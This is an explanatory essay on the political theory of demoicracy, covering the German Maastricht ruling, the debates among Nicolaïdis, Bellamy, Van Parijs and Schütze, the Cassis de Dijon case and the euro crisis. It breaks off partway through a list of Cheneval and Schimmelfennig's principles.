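# Demoicracy: how distinct peoples can govern together without becoming one people, and whether an AI could serve them that way

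## What is a demoicracy, and what problem does it answer?

Demoicracy is a theory of how several peoples can make binding decisions together without becoming one people. Political theorists and lawyers have developed it since the early 2000s, mostly with the European Union (EU) in mind, to describe how the EU works and to judge how democratic it is. The name combines the Greek *demoi*, the plural of *demos*, with *kratos*, meaning power or rule. A demos is a people that governs itself as one political body, and democracy is usually understood as rule by one such people.

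The EU fits that understanding badly, because it makes law for 27 countries. The European Commission, which has one member from each country, proposes the laws and checks that governments apply them. Ministers from the national governments meet in the Council to amend and adopt the proposals. The European Parliament, whose members citizens elect directly every five years, shares that task in most fields. The Court of Justice interprets the laws, and since the 1960s it has held that they prevail over national law and that individuals can rely on many of them in national courts. (The European Council, where heads of state or government meet, is a separate body that sets the Union's general direction.)

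On many subjects the Council decides by majority, so a law can bind a country whose minister voted against it. A Portuguese voter who dislikes such a law can help vote out the Portuguese government and choose among candidates for Portugal's seats in the Parliament, but has no vote on the other 26 governments. National democracies also have losing minorities, who generally accept losing because they see the majority as part of the same people and expect to win some other time. It is much less clear that this holds among 27 peoples, and demoicracy is one answer to how they can govern together if it does not.

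### The no-demos thesis

The most influential version of the argument that they do not came from a German court case. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 established the European Union, created a citizenship of the Union and opened the way to a single currency. Four Green members of the European Parliament and Manfred Brunner, a former chairman of the liberal FDP in Bavaria, filed complaints against it with Germany's constitutional court. According to the German Foreign Office and Federal Ministry of Finance's *Constitutional Reservations against Maastricht Dismissed* (1993), they claimed that the treaty violated state sovereignty.

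In its *Judgment of 12 October 1993* (1993), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Maastricht Treaty, on conditions. Article 38 of the German constitution gives citizens a vote for the Bundestag, the national parliament, and the judges read it as a right to influence public power through that vote. A treaty would violate this right if it moved so much of the Bundestag's power elsewhere that the vote lost its meaning. The judges found that the Maastricht Treaty did not go so far, because it set up an association of sovereign states (a *Staatenverbund*), not a state based on one sovereign European people. Since there was no such people to authorise the Union, the peoples of the member states had to do so, primarily through their national parliaments, which the European Parliament could only supplement. The Bundestag therefore had to keep functions and powers of substantial importance,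 and German authorities could not apply European acts that went beyond what it had approved.

Under the wider claim, which scholars call the no-demos thesis, the EU cannot be a full democracy because there is no single European people. This is stronger than the ruling, in which the judges spoke of the "current state of development" and thought the European Parliament's role could grow if the member states gave it a common electoral law and more influence over legislation. Kalypso Nicolaïdis, in *The Idea of European Demoicracy*, the 2012 chapter that gives the theory its standard definition, reads the thesis as an empirical statement meant to justify caution for the time being. She finds it paradoxical that defenders of national sovereignty have since treated it as a settled basis for their position. The court has not moved far, however. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the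 judgment of the Second Senate of 30 June 2009* (2009), on the later Lisbon Treaty, again makes the peoples of the member states the subjects of democratic legitimation.

One account of why the lack of a common people matters comes from German constitutional lawyers of the Weimar period, who held that a people must be homogeneous. *Staatsvolk and homogeneity* explains that this means some tie of language, history or tradition must unite it. The Maastricht judges still referred to this idea, though many existing states would struggle to meet the condition. Philippe Van Parijs, a Belgian philosopher who wants more integration, gives a more modest reason in the Green European Journal's *European Democracy as a Tool for Social Justice*. Europeans do not share a language, so national publics seldom hear the arguments that prevail next door and find it hard to organise across borders. Survey figures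 also suggest that Europeans do not see themselves as one people. Nicolaïdis cites a finding from 2010 that two-thirds of them described themselves by their nationality only, and fewer than a third as both national and European. The figures are old, and how people describe themselves is at best a rough guide to whether they would accept defeat in a European vote.

### Two answers and the premise they share

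Those who accept that there is no European people have usually drawn one of two conclusions. Sovereigntists, as their opponents call them, want democracy to stay national. Nicolaïdis counts the political philosophers David Miller in Britain and Pierre Manent in France among them. She distinguishes conservatives, who fear for national identity, from progressives, who fear for self-government and social justice. Both groups hold that taxpayers will make sacrifices for strangers only if they already belong to the same political community. On this view, the Union should do only what national parliaments can authorise and control.

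Federalists want Europe to acquire what it lacks. Jürgen Habermas made their case in 2001 in *Why Europe Needs a Constitution*, starting from the achievements that sovereigntists also want to protect: civil rights, and the welfare and education without which those rights mean little. He thought nation-states could no longer secure these alone. Competition for capital pushes each government towards lower taxes and greater inequality. The common currency had also taken monetary policy away from national governments, while leaving them in charge of taxes and social policy even though they react differently to the same events. By acting together, governments could recover some of the power they had lost.

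Habermas saw a difficulty in joint policies of this kind because they redistribute money. He argued that indirect authority through national governments is enough for treaties and for measures that only require states to refrain from doing things, but not for redistribution. He also thought a common currency could not make citizens see Europe as a political community. That required a political act of foundation, and therefore a constitution, which would create a "state of nation-states". Nicolaïdis reports that, in the constitutional debates of those years, Habermas and the German foreign minister Joschka Fischer argued that Europeans could and should forge a European demos, as nations had once forged theirs.

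Her main point is that both camps assume a democracy needs exactly one people. Since Europe has no such people, on this assumption it can only keep democracy where the peoples already are or make one people out of many. She uses the German jurist Carl Schmitt to illustrate how close the two positions are. Schmitt tied sovereignty to a single people, a single state and a single constitution, and so became a hero of the national camp. Yet he could also accept a federation of peoples, because he believed it would eventually become a unitary state with a single people.

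Nicolaïdis writes that the court was right about the missing demos, "but so what?" She argues that several peoples can jointly hold constituent power, the authority to found a political order and set its basic rules, without first becoming "Euromen" as French peasants once became Frenchmen.

That is so far only an assertion that democracy can do without the premise. Cheneval, Lavenex and Schimmelfennig (2015) give reasons for it in *Demoi-cracy in the European Union*. Many basic rights, such as freedom of association and freedom to leave a country, extend across borders and to non-citizens, so political argument crosses borders too. More fundamentally, no people was created by a democratic procedure, and democratic theory has no account of how one could be, since someone must first decide who votes. Theory therefore cannot show whether Europe ought to have one people or many. Cheneval and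 colleagues argue for many by appealing to self-determination, the same value that condemns colonial rule. They argue that people should be able to affirm their own institutions, and that where they affirm several separate sets, nobody should merge them by force.

The argument shows that a plurality of peoples is not a defect in itself, but not that people who feel no common bond will accept being outvoted by one another, which is the practical worry behind the no-demos thesis. Nicolaïdis largely grants this point. She says that there is no Europe-wide polity in which most citizens would accept the rule of a pan-European majority, and that integration sacrifices some democracy that a simple change of scale cannot restore.

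Robert Schütze (2020), in *Models of Demoicracy*, argues that Nicolaïdis misdescribes her opponents. He thinks the aim of merging Europe into a single polity with state-like institutions belongs to an older federalism, and that she is wrong to attribute it to supporters of supranational institutions in general. His objection has some force, since many who want a stronger Commission or Parliament have never asked for a European people to replace the national ones. Her description fits Habermas better. She quotes him as hoping, at the time of the constitutional debate, that Europe would acquire "the status of a State".

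### Peoples as states and as citizens

A demoicracy, in Nicolaïdis's definition, is a union of peoples who "govern together but not as one", and who take part in it both as states and as citizens. A people takes part as a state when its government speaks for it as a unit, as in the Council, and as citizens when its members act as individuals with their own rights and votes, as in elections to the European Parliament.

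A state can agree to something that some of its citizens oppose. Suppose a Danish government accepts weaker rules on pesticides in return for a concession on fisheries. Denmark as a state has consented, but a Danish organic farmer whose party is in opposition has not, and she may have more in common on this question with farmers in Austria than with her own minister. A union that counted only governments would ignore her objection, but if it counted only individuals, large countries could easily outvote Denmark. Nicolaïdis wants both states and citizens to count, and she thinks the Union neglected citizens for a long time. During its first three decades, the consent of governments seemed to be enough, and citizens judged the results but had little part in the process. Since the end of the Cold War, they have demanded a part in it.

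Nicolaïdis uses the idea both to describe the EU, which she calls a "demoicracy-in-the-making", and as a standard for criticising it. This risks circularity, because a standard drawn from the EU may simply justify the EU. She recognises the danger, and so counts as norms only practices that fit the idea of a third way and that emerged from negotiations whose procedures restrained the strong. She builds the standard mainly on non-domination, meaning that no people is subject to another's arbitrary power, and on mutual recognition, meaning that each people accepts the others' institutions as valid without making them identical to its own. She also admits that such a union may be "an unstable and temporary equilibrium", always liable to fuse or break apart.

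Schütze finds Nicolaïdis's account much too loose. He complains that she never settles what a "union of peoples" is, what it means to "govern together", or what "not as one" rules out. She also refuses to define a people by a shared identity, partly because people define such identities against outsiders. His sharpest question is on what grounds she can then hold the no-demos thesis, that there is no European people. She has the beginnings of a reply in her suggestion that citizens may form a distinct people if they regard their national institutions as the centre of their democratic life. But then the number of peoples in Europe depends on what citizens currently think, which could change.

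### From complaint to ideal

The word "demoicracy" began as a criticism. Van Parijs coined it in a chapter on whether the European Union should become more democratic, which Nicolaïdis dates to 1998 and Schütze to 1997. He used "demoi-cracy" for an arrangement in which nations remain the units of politics and citizens have only an indirect say through their governments, and he urged Europe to move on to "demos-cracy". Parodi (2018) likewise describes the term as a criticism of the primacy that the peoples had over the Union in practice. Nicolaïdis used the word approvingly, for an arrangement worth keeping and improving, in a 2003 book chapter and a 2004 article in *Foreign Affairs*, both written during the dispute over a European constitution.

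The reversal is partly a change in what the term means. Van Parijs's later essay describes a range between two extremes. At the demos-cratic end, the central government needs only a majority of the whole population across all member countries. At the demoi-cratic end, representatives of each country bargain until they reach a decision. He places the EU between them because it has a directly elected Parliament, but ministers still bargain in the Council, and small countries have more seats in the Parliament than their populations would give them. His demoi-cracy is a union of peoples only as states, whereas Nicolaïdis's also includes peoples as citizens, so he would call much of what she calls demoicracy a mixture.

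Nor does Van Parijs want to abolish the mixture. Stable democracies with a divided public, such as Switzerland and Belgium, make room for the division in their central institutions, and he thinks Europe must do the same. He and Nicolaïdis still disagree about direction. Van Parijs values democracy as a means to justice, above all because politicians who must justify themselves in public to everyone their decisions affect cannot easily plead for their own group alone. He therefore wants candidates for European office to face voters all over Europe, and would elect some members of the Parliament from a single Europe-wide constituency. In *Just Europe*, he also counts a transfer union, which redistributes income across borders, a common electoral space and a shared language among the requirements of further integration. Nicolaïdis prefers links between existing democracies, such as cooperation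 among national parliaments, to a stronger centre. Van Parijs thinks that national parliamentarians, who answer only to their own voters, would mostly use the powers this gave them to defend the national interest. Nicolaïdis concedes that such cooperation can be harder to achieve than giving the European Parliament more power.

### Alliance, federal state, multinational state

Comparing demoicracy with other arrangements between peoples helps to define it. NATO decides by consensus, and courts do not have to apply its decisions as law to private citizens. Cheneval and colleagues doubt that organisations of this type need demoicracy, since each government can refuse its consent and is answerable at home for giving it. The need arises when majorities can bind outvoted members, when shared law overrides national law, or when the organisation starts to deal with taxation, welfare or the use of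 force. The United Nations Charter opens in the name of "the Peoples", and Schütze mentions the question of whether the UN is a demoicracy, but that wording alone does not make it one.

Germany is a federal state whose regions, the *Länder*, have their own parliaments and take part in federal legislation, but its constitution rests on the authority of one German people, and no region may leave by its own decision. In a demoicracy, the member peoples hand over powers for particular purposes and can, at least in theory, take them back. Nicolaïdis therefore welcomes the right to leave the Union, which she says federalists deplore. Still, the boundary between a demoicracy and a federal state is the hardest to draw. Schütze looks for precursors of demoicracy in American constitutional history, where he finds a double system in which citizens belong both to their state and to the whole.

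The United Kingdom is a multinational state. England and Scotland founded it by treaty in 1707 and merged their parliaments into one. The Scots remained a nation, and the treaty preserved some of their old rights, but the parliament at Westminster represented a single British people. Schütze concludes that there is no government of peoples where the constitution does not represent them as peoples, however distinct they remain in culture and feeling. Scotland has had its own parliament again since 1999, which complicates the example, though Westminster keeps the legal power to legislate for Scotland.

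Nicolaïdis advises remaining agnostic about whether demoicracy is valid beyond the EU, so any wider use of the idea needs its own defence. One such use concerns AI systems that act on idealized values, meaning what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer. The designers of such a system would have to choose whether to treat humanity as a single source of those values or each people as a separate source.

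## What must peoples grant one another to govern together without merging?

Nicolaïdis derives her norms of demoicracy from what Europeans wanted to escape. The Communities that became the EU grew out of two world wars, and she traces war to two attitudes, the will to subordinate other peoples and the refusal to recognise them. Her first two norms are their opposites, non-domination and mutual recognition. A third is that the union's members should follow the same principles towards outsiders as among themselves. She treats each norm as a cluster of related ideas, grouping trust, solidarity and loyalty with recognition, for instance. She also raises conflicts between the norms, not all of which she settles.

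### Non-domination

Non-domination comes from republican political theory, above all from the philosopher Philip Pettit. It concerns a person's standing rather than their daily treatment. A slave whose master never gives an order is still a slave, because the master could give one at any time. Likewise, a large state may dominate a small neighbour even while treating it well, if the large state's goodwill is the only thing restraining it.

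The British political theorist Richard Bellamy (2013) argues in *'An ever closer union among the peoples of Europe'* that a government is legitimate if it represents its people, that is, if citizens control it on equal terms. A government under outside pressure cannot represent its people in this way, however well it runs its own elections, and the pressure need not involve threats. One country may clean up a river while another keeps polluting it upstream. A powerful state can dictate terms of trade because it controls a market that a weaker one needs, and a company can threaten to leave a country whose taxes it dislikes. Ministers then do what outsiders expect and describe this as responsible. Bellamy adds that even if the resulting deal is economically fair, the people is still wronged because it has lost control of its own affairs.

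Nicolaïdis distinguishes domination between peoples from domination by the centre. Domination between peoples was the original worry, since Germany and France had each tried to rule the continent, and it survives in a milder form she calls "soft domination". Domination by the centre arises when states transfer powers to common institutions, which a permanent majority or an unaccountable official may capture. Protecting against one danger can increase the other. A strong Commission and Court can stop a large member from bullying a small one, but they can also impose more on every member. Nicolaïdis asks what to do if some central domination is necessary to curb domination between peoples, and leaves the question open.

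She does not expect differences in power to disappear from a union that includes both Germany and Malta, and wants only to curb the arbitrary use of power. Bellamy describes in more detail how a union could do so. Its members would all be representative democracies and would control its institutions jointly and as equals. They would not discriminate against one another's citizens, and membership would be voluntary. He thinks the EU treaties largely meet these conditions, though practice often falls short.

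### Constitutional tolerance

Joseph Weiler, a legal scholar whose work Nicolaïdis draws on throughout, has a demanding idea of what "voluntary" means, which he calls constitutional tolerance. As Nicolaïdis presents it, peoples choose to merge parts of their democratic orders, they must be able to reverse that choice, and nobody may assume their consent is permanent.

A Bavarian who dislikes a German federal law still belongs to the people that made it. But when Danish officials apply a European law that Danes opposed, they accept a rule made largely by foreigners. They do so because Denmark has chosen this arrangement and continues to choose it. Weiler calls such a union a "community of others".

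If consent is never final, it is hard to say whether the EU's Court of Justice or a national constitutional court should have final authority. Nicolaïdis reports that the legal theorists Miguel Maduro and Mattias Kumm would deliberately leave this question open so that neither side can simply command the other. That protects the peoples from the centre but leaves some uncertainty about what the law is.

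Consent also depends on what a people can do when it disagrees. Weiler described a bargain that held for the Community's first three decades. As European law became more binding, governments could no longer quietly ignore rules they disliked, but they kept a veto over new ones by insisting on unanimity. Majority voting has since removed that veto in most fields. The treaties now include a formal right to leave, though Nicolaïdis grants that one may doubt whether it is usable in practice. If a people can leave only by doing itself ruinous harm, its staying is weak evidence that it still consents.

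### Mutual recognition and the Cassis de Dijon case

Non-domination mostly requires peoples to refrain from certain acts. Recognition requires more than that, and more than toleration, since groups can tolerate one another while knowing nothing of each other's lives. Nicolaïdis wants peoples to take an interest in their neighbours' politics, and to recognise one another's social contracts and memories as well as their institutions. Her example is a Spaniard who can turn to another member state's consulate when travelling outside the Union, and so becomes "a bit Italian". She writes that under genuine recognition it is no longer quite the same to be French or Greek.

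In law the term has a narrower meaning, which goes back to a dispute about blackcurrant liqueur. Rewe, a German retail group, wanted to import Cassis de Dijon from France, and the German authorities refused because it was too weak. *Judgment of the European Court of Justice in the case Rewe-Zentral AG*, a case note from HSE, a university in Moscow, gives the minimum strength under the West German rules as 25 per cent alcohol. Cassis has between 15 and 20. Rewe went to court, and a tax court in Hesse asked the Court of Justice whether the minimum was compatible with Article 30 of the Treaty of Rome, which banned quotas on imports between member states and "measures having equivalent effect". The difficulty was that the minimum applied to German firms too.

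In *Cassis de Dijon* (1979), the European Court of Justice held that each state could regulate alcohol on its own territory because there was no common rule. The Commission had proposed one, but the Council had not approved it. Where differences between national laws obstructed trade, states had to accept the obstacles if the rules behind them were necessary for certain public purposes, in particular effective tax supervision, public health, fair trading and consumer protection.

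Germany therefore had to show that its minimum served one of these purposes. It argued that weak spirits accustom people to alcohol more easily than strong ones, and that weak drinks compete unfairly with strong ones because they are taxed less. The judges were not convinced, since Germans could already buy many weak drinks and often diluted the strong ones, and a label stating the strength would tell buyers what they were getting. They found that in practice the rule mainly favoured strong drinks by shutting out products from other countries, and concluded that Germany could not apply it to drinks lawfully made and marketed in another member state.

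The ruling let Germany keep applying its minimum to its own producers, but Germany could no longer make French producers obey it. From then on, an importing country had to presume that the exporting country's rules were good enough, unless it could prove that it needed to apply its own.

If the Council had adopted the pending harmonization proposal, one European rule would have replaced the French and German ones. Each people would have had a voice in making it through its minister, while none would have kept its own rule. Under recognition, both countries keep their rules, but Germans must live with the effects of a French law they have no vote on. Nicolaïdis sees this problem and suggests that citizens should have a say in foreign rules that affect them as consumers, clients or parents, but she does not explain how. Since the 1980s, the EU has often combined the two methods by harmonizing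 basic safety requirements and leaving the remaining differences to recognition.

The case also shows that recognition between peoples may need a strong centre. France and Germany had not agreed to accept each other's liqueurs. The Court made Germany accept French ones, and it also decides which of a people's reasons for an exception count.

Recognition is more contentious outside trade. Nicolaïdis mentions same-sex marriage and refugee status, where one country may refuse to recognise a status that another has granted. She also warns that governments can use recognition to strengthen their coercive powers over individuals. Under the European arrest warrant, for example, a court in one member state hands over a suspect to another state with only limited review of the case. The court is recognising the other state's power over a person, whereas *Cassis* required a state to recognise a freedom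 that the producer already had at home.

### Does a common market wear peoples down?

The German government also objected in the *Cassis* case that if every drink that was legal where it was made could circulate freely, the lowest minimum alcohol content in any member state would become the standard for all. The worry was plausible. In 1989 the Community adopted common definitions of spirits, with a general minimum of 15 per cent.

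The philosopher John Rawls raised a broader version of this worry in a private letter to Van Parijs in June 1998. Their exchange, published after Rawls's death as *Three letters on The Law of Peoples and the European Union* (Rawls and Van Parijs, 2003), began with Van Parijs's objections to *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls's theory of fair relations between peoples. Rawls favoured the difference principle within a society, under which inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst off. He required much less between peoples, mainly a duty to assist societies too burdened to sustain decent institutions.

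Van Parijs feared that richer groups would use this distinction to escape their obligations. Flemish cultural organisations in Belgium wanted to split the national welfare state between Dutch and French speakers, and he thought they could find support in Rawls's book. He proposed instead that where people move, meet and depend on one another enough, they ought to form a common demos, even across cultures, if only to enforce justice between them.

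Rawls thought Van Parijs had misread him, because the duty of assistance concerned burdened societies, not the terms of a union between Belgium and the Netherlands. He held that liberal peoples could unite if the voters of each agreed after thorough discussion, and that the voters would then choose a conception of justice for the new union. But he asked how far Europeans wanted to go, and thought much would be lost if the EU became a federal union like the United States. He suspected a conflict between a large open market and nation-states with their own institutions, memories and traditions of social policy. Banks and the "capitalist business class" wanted such a market for profit, he wrote, and the long-term result would be "a civil society awash in a meaningless consumerism".

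Nicolaïdis replies in a footnote that Rawls overstates the threat, because a European market built through "managed mutual recognition" instead of harmonization need not reduce the diversity of national policies. *Cassis* partly supports her, since trade could begin before there was a common definition of a liqueur. But her reply addresses uniform rules better than it addresses competition. A people may be free to keep a strict rule and still struggle to do so if firms working under a laxer rule elsewhere can sell in its territory.

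One of Bellamy's examples is the *Laval* case of 2007. A Latvian company had sent its own builders to work in Sweden, and Swedish unions blockaded the site to make it sign a Swedish collective agreement. The Court of Justice ruled against the unions. Bellamy reads this and three similar judgments as putting market freedoms above a balance between labour and capital that each people had negotiated at home. He also objects to rulings on public services, such as *Watts* (2006), which concerned a British patient who had a hip operation in France and wanted the National Health Service to pay. He argues that the rights these rulings grant come without a duty to contribute to the services. In Latvia, however, the *Laval* blockade looked like a rich country shutting out workers from a poorer one, so each people could claim that the other had refused to recognise it.

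Rawls offers no evidence that markets dissolve peoples, and surveys suggest that national identity, at least, is durable. Bellamy cites findings that fewer than 15 per cent of EU citizens consistently see themselves as European, while around 40 per cent call their identity exclusively national. The second figure is well below the two-thirds in the poll that Nicolaïdis uses, so the results depend heavily on the question asked. But neither result suggests that peoples are merging after half a century of market-building. Rawls has a stronger case on "traditions of social policy", which the labour cases show to be under real pressure.

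Van Parijs draws the opposite conclusion from Rawls. In his later essay, he argues that Rawls's theory would have Europeans give up the federal project, but that Thomas Nagel's account of justice and a global account both call for more integration. Nagel ties the strict demands of justice to shared subjection to a common authority. The choice is then between limiting the market to protect existing peoples and extending solidarity to match the market. Nicolaïdis's "managed" alternative depends heavily on how generously the Union allows exceptions for the policies its peoples care about most.

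### Consistency inside and outside

Non-domination and recognition are easier to defend if they also apply beyond the border. Nicolaïdis's third norm comes partly from her distrust of a shared European identity. The outsiders she has in mind are Islam, China and the United States, and she points out that many Muslims already live in Europe. She thinks Habermas departed from the spirit of demoicracy when he set the European Union against the United States. She also objects to presenting the EU as a model for the world, which reminds her of the "standards of civilization" that Europeans used to justify empire.

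In her later work, Nicolaïdis applies the norm to the EU's relations with other countries. Foreign companies often adopt EU rules to keep their access to the European market, so the Union can shape other countries' standards without asking anyone. In *The power surplus* (2021), Garcia Bercero and Nicolaïdis advise the Union to use this power to make its rules compatible with those of others, again through managed mutual recognition, and not as a weapon for unrelated aims. In *Reversing the Gaze* (2023), Nicolaïdis and Youngs argue that the Union, which has long taught democracy abroad, should learn from reformers elsewhere how to resist attacks on democracy.

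Of the three norms, this one is the weakest guide to decisions. Outsiders have no seat in the Council and cannot bring a government before the Court of Justice as easily as a member can. Consistency therefore depends largely on the Union's own restraint, and under the norm of non-domination, peoples should not rely on such restraint.

### From norms to guiding principles

Nicolaïdis draws ten guiding principles from the EU's history, and took them further in a 2013 article on the crisis. Her chapter names them with little explanation, though most connect with arguments she makes elsewhere in it:

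- the autonomy of each people;
- safeguards in the central institutions against imbalances of power, such as extra parliamentary seats for small countries;
- a preference for pluralities over majorities, in keeping with her praise for compromise;
- rights that individuals can use across borders;
- legal recognition of equivalent rules, as in *Cassis de Dijon*;
- domestic mediation of European disciplines, so that national institutions have a part in how common rules reach citizens;
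- more power for lower levels of government and for individuals;
- direct accountability, as through the European Parliament, alongside indirect accountability through national governments;
- a shared citizenship among peoples, which does not replace the national ones;
- a commitment to political diversity.

The list does not rank its items. In *Watts*, cross-border rights conflicted with a people's autonomy in deciding how to ration its own health service. The euro crisis tested domestic mediation and the safeguards against unequal power most severely.

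### The euro crisis

In 2010 investors stopped lending to Greece at rates it could afford. The other euro states and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) lent instead, on condition that Greece cut spending, raise taxes and change its pension and labour laws. Officials from the European Commission, the European Central Bank and the IMF checked its progress before lenders released each instalment.

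Bellamy wrote in 2013 that creditor states had come to dominate debtor states, "precisely the sort of situation the EU exists to prevent". He thought selfishness was only part of the cause. The founders of the single currency had expected it to make the member economies converge, but it reinforced their differences. The Union had no authority to redistribute money between peoples, so it could only help debtors to borrow, and governments that lent wanted to protect their taxpayers. New budget rules then took key decisions away from national politicians. Much of this happened outside the Union's normal procedures, partly through a separate treaty, and this sidelined the Commission, the Parliament and even the Council.

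Nicolaïdis and Youngs (2014) point out in *Europe's democracy trilemma* that conditions for one country differ from rules for all. Members were used to binding themselves collectively, but bailout conditions fell on particular states and could drastically narrow their voters' choices. Governments tried to replace these conditions with common rules, but they gave the centre more power without a treaty change, which would have required the consent of every member, including the debtors. The IMF at least comes from outside a country and leaves again, whereas the Union is supposed to belong to the peoples it supervises.

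Greek voters tested these arguments in 2015. In January they elected a government led by the left-wing party Syriza, which had promised to end austerity. When talks with the lenders broke down, the prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, called a referendum on their latest terms. The European Central Bank then refused to increase emergency credit for Greek banks, and the government closed them and limited cash withdrawals to 60 euros a day. On 5 July, 61 per cent voted No. The German finance ministry raised the possibility of Greece leaving the euro for at least five years. On 13 July, Tsipras accepted the outline of a third loan programme, worth up to 86 billion euros, on terms that many observers thought harsher than those the voters had rejected. Greece also had to agree draft laws in the relevant areas with the lenders before submitting them to its parliament.

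The Greek government seemed to have been forced to accept a new loan programme after its people voted No in a referendum. The lending governments answered that the other eighteen peoples using the euro had voters too. The German Bundestag had to approve the new programme. Slovakia, where average incomes were lower than in Greece, had refused to join the first Greek loan, and its government fell in 2011 in a dispute over the euro rescue fund. Neither people could use a referendum to decide for the other, whether on Slovak lending or Greek pensions.

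This argument is sound within limits, and demoicrats have particular reason to accept it. On Bellamy's account, each people is responsible for social justice at home, and cooperation between them should leave all of them better off. If outsiders may not dictate Greek policy, they may not commandeer Slovak taxes either. But the argument shows only that creditors could refuse to lend, not that they could attach any condition they liked. Asking for reliable accounts or a budget surplus protects the lender's money, while a right to approve draft laws gives foreign governments a share in another people's legislation.

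The two sides also had very different fallbacks, meaning what would happen to each people if they reached no joint decision. Slovakia would have lost some of what it had already put at risk. Greece would probably have lost its banking system and its currency, and the treaties provided no way to leave the euro while staying in the Union. Consent in these circumstances is far from the renewable choice that Weiler had in mind. Greeks re-elected Tsipras in September, after he had signed, which suggests that many preferred the programme to the alternative. But the result is weak evidence of how free the choice was, since the main opposition party had also voted for the programme.

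Federalist critics conclude that a union of separate peoples cannot sustain a shared currency. Habermas renewed his call for a political union, and Van Parijs's test of mobility and mutual dependence also supports one. Nicolaïdis and Youngs share Habermas's complaint about technocrats and market pressure, but they think it too simple to say that Europe must either federate fully or separate its economies. Bellamy objects that a political union would make the problem worse, because citizens of such different countries would have even less control over a common government than they have over their own.

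The two defenders of demoicracy disagree about the euro. Bellamy suspects that it went beyond what a union of peoples can legitimately do. Nicolaïdis thinks a single currency need not conflict with a plurality of peoples, and that everything depends on how they run it. The Greek case favours Bellamy, since euro membership made refusal so costly. Bellamy still allows for generous but temporary transfers between members if these keep each people able to govern itself, though he does not work out how the paying peoples would come to agree.

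The EU's 27 governments did agree once, in July 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic. They decided to borrow 750 billion euros together and give more than half of it away as grants, with the largest sums going to Italy and Spain. Every member state had to ratify the borrowing. Each government drafted its own spending plan, although the Commission and the Council still had to approve it. The governments presented the fund as a one-off response to a shock that no member had caused, whereas the lenders of 2010 had not seen the Greek debt that way.

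## Who gives a union of peoples its authority, and who may leave it?

Every member state had to ratify the pandemic fund because it raised the limit on how much the Union may require them to pay in total. Ordinary European laws don't need this approval. Political theorists similarly distinguish between founding a political order and governing within it. They call the authority to found one constituent power. Demoicrats disagree about who holds this power in a union of several peoples, and about how much of it the founders keep once the union exists.

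### Founding and governing

Schütze takes the distinction from the social contract theories of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. For John Locke, individuals form a community only if each of them consents, but after that the majority acts for all. Jean-Jacques Rousseau also thought that only the founding pact required unanimity. If every later decision required it too, any member could stop the others from acting, and there would be no government. Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès, a theorist of the French Revolution, added that citizens who cannot accept the majority's laws may leave, so the majority binds them only while they choose to stay.

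On Schütze's account, the same division applies when the contracting parties are peoples. Eighteenth-century lawyers such as Emer de Vattel recognized two ways for states to unite. They could form a league, in which each stayed sovereign and their envoys decided by agreement, or merge into a new state, as England and Scotland did. Neither arrangement is a government of several peoples. Schütze finds a middle case in the United States of 1787, where the peoples of the states set up a common government in which they could be outvoted, while keeping their own governments.

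The American case also shows that unanimity can be less strict than it sounds. The Articles of Confederation, the earlier agreement between the states, allowed changes only if all thirteen consented. The drafters of the new constitution instead let it take effect among any nine states that ratified it. George Washington was already president when North Carolina and Rhode Island joined. No state came under the constitution without ratifying it, but the last two had to choose between joining and standing alone.

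A people's consent also differs from a person's because it is usually the consent of a majority. French voters approved the Maastricht Treaty in September 1992 by 51 per cent, and the other 49 per cent were bound by a treaty they had rejected. In October 2024 Moldovans voted by just over 50 per cent to make EU membership a goal in their constitution, and the votes of citizens living abroad decided the result. Requiring every people to agree protects each people from the others, but not the minority within a people.

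The EU treaties broadly follow the division between founding and governing, since majorities can pass laws but cannot change the treaties. Under the ordinary procedure for changing them, a convention of parliamentarians, governments and the Commission usually prepares a text. All the governments must then agree on it, and every member state must ratify it by its own constitutional procedure. New members need the consent of the European Parliament and a treaty that all existing members ratify. Leaving is the only constitutional change that a member can make alone.

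Schütze thinks this leaves out much of what happened. The Court of Justice's rulings on the primacy of European law changed the basis of the Union as deeply as most treaties have, and governments accepted them only afterwards, sometimes reluctantly. He regards such rulings as informal amendments, and a people's veto over the text of a treaty gives that people little protection against them.

### Four models

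Schütze sorts existing theories of demoicracy into three models and adds a fourth of his own. In all four, a people may leave the union by its own decision. They differ over who may change the basic rules and how much majorities may decide.

Nicolaïdis describes demoicracy as a third way between cooperation among governments and a European state. In her 2012 chapter, several peoples hold constituent power together, although Schütze finds her position so unclear that he credits her with no account of constituent power. She wants treaty changes to require everyone's consent. In a 2013 article, which Schütze quotes, she argues that European citizens will not and should not accept being bound by a majority of Europeans. She also objected to counting population in the Council's votes, because this gives up the equality of states. She would rather rely on mutual recognition and links between national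 parliaments. She calls the right to leave "the ultimate mark of demoicracy" and thinks it should be practically possible to leave parts of the Union as well as the whole.

Schütze concludes that this is close to ordinary cooperation between governments. He is somewhat unfair to her 2012 chapter, which includes direct accountability through the European Parliament among its guiding principles. But he is right that she says far more about what majorities should not do than about how the peoples should decide when they disagree.

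Bellamy calls his association of self-governing peoples republican intergovernmentalism. An essay in the Catalan journal IDEES describes the theory's main requirement as a two-level game, in which elected governments negotiate agreements and the citizens of each state endorse them. Treaty changes therefore need the approval of every people, directly or through its parliament. Because some peoples have a greater stake than others in a given policy, Bellamy also accepts opt-outs, which let a state stay out of one policy while remaining a member.

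According to Schütze, who relies partly on a 2019 book, Bellamy wants to remove majority decisions from the Union and would ultimately abolish the European Parliament. In a 2013 article, however, Bellamy accepts a mixture of consensus and large majorities, and treats the Parliament as an assembly of separate peoples because its seats are allocated by country. He says joint decisions should leave every people better off, with compensation for temporary losers. That condition is hard to apply. With fishing quotas, one of his examples, every coastal people gains if fish stocks survive, but a larger share for one means a smaller share for another.

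Francis Cheneval, a Swiss philosopher, calls his version multilateral democracy. Cheneval and Schimmelfennig (2011), in *The Case for Demoicracy in the EU*, derive its principles from a thought experiment of Rawls's, the original position. Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what place they would have in it. He later repeated the exercise with representatives of peoples. Cheneval and Schimmelfennig combine the two, so that representatives of individuals and of peoples choose together. Neither group would accept an order that left it out. They arrive at seven principles:

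- each people stays sovereign over entry, exit and the basic rules;
- the union and its members do not discriminate between member peoples or their citizens;
- members open their borders to one another's citizens and gradually give those who settle full rights;
- citizens and peoples have equal rights in making laws;
- common law takes precedence, but national constitutional courts share jurisdiction over questions of sovereignty;
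- each people may limit public services and schooling to its own languages, while common institutions use all the official languages, or share the cost of a common one if translation becomes unmanageable;
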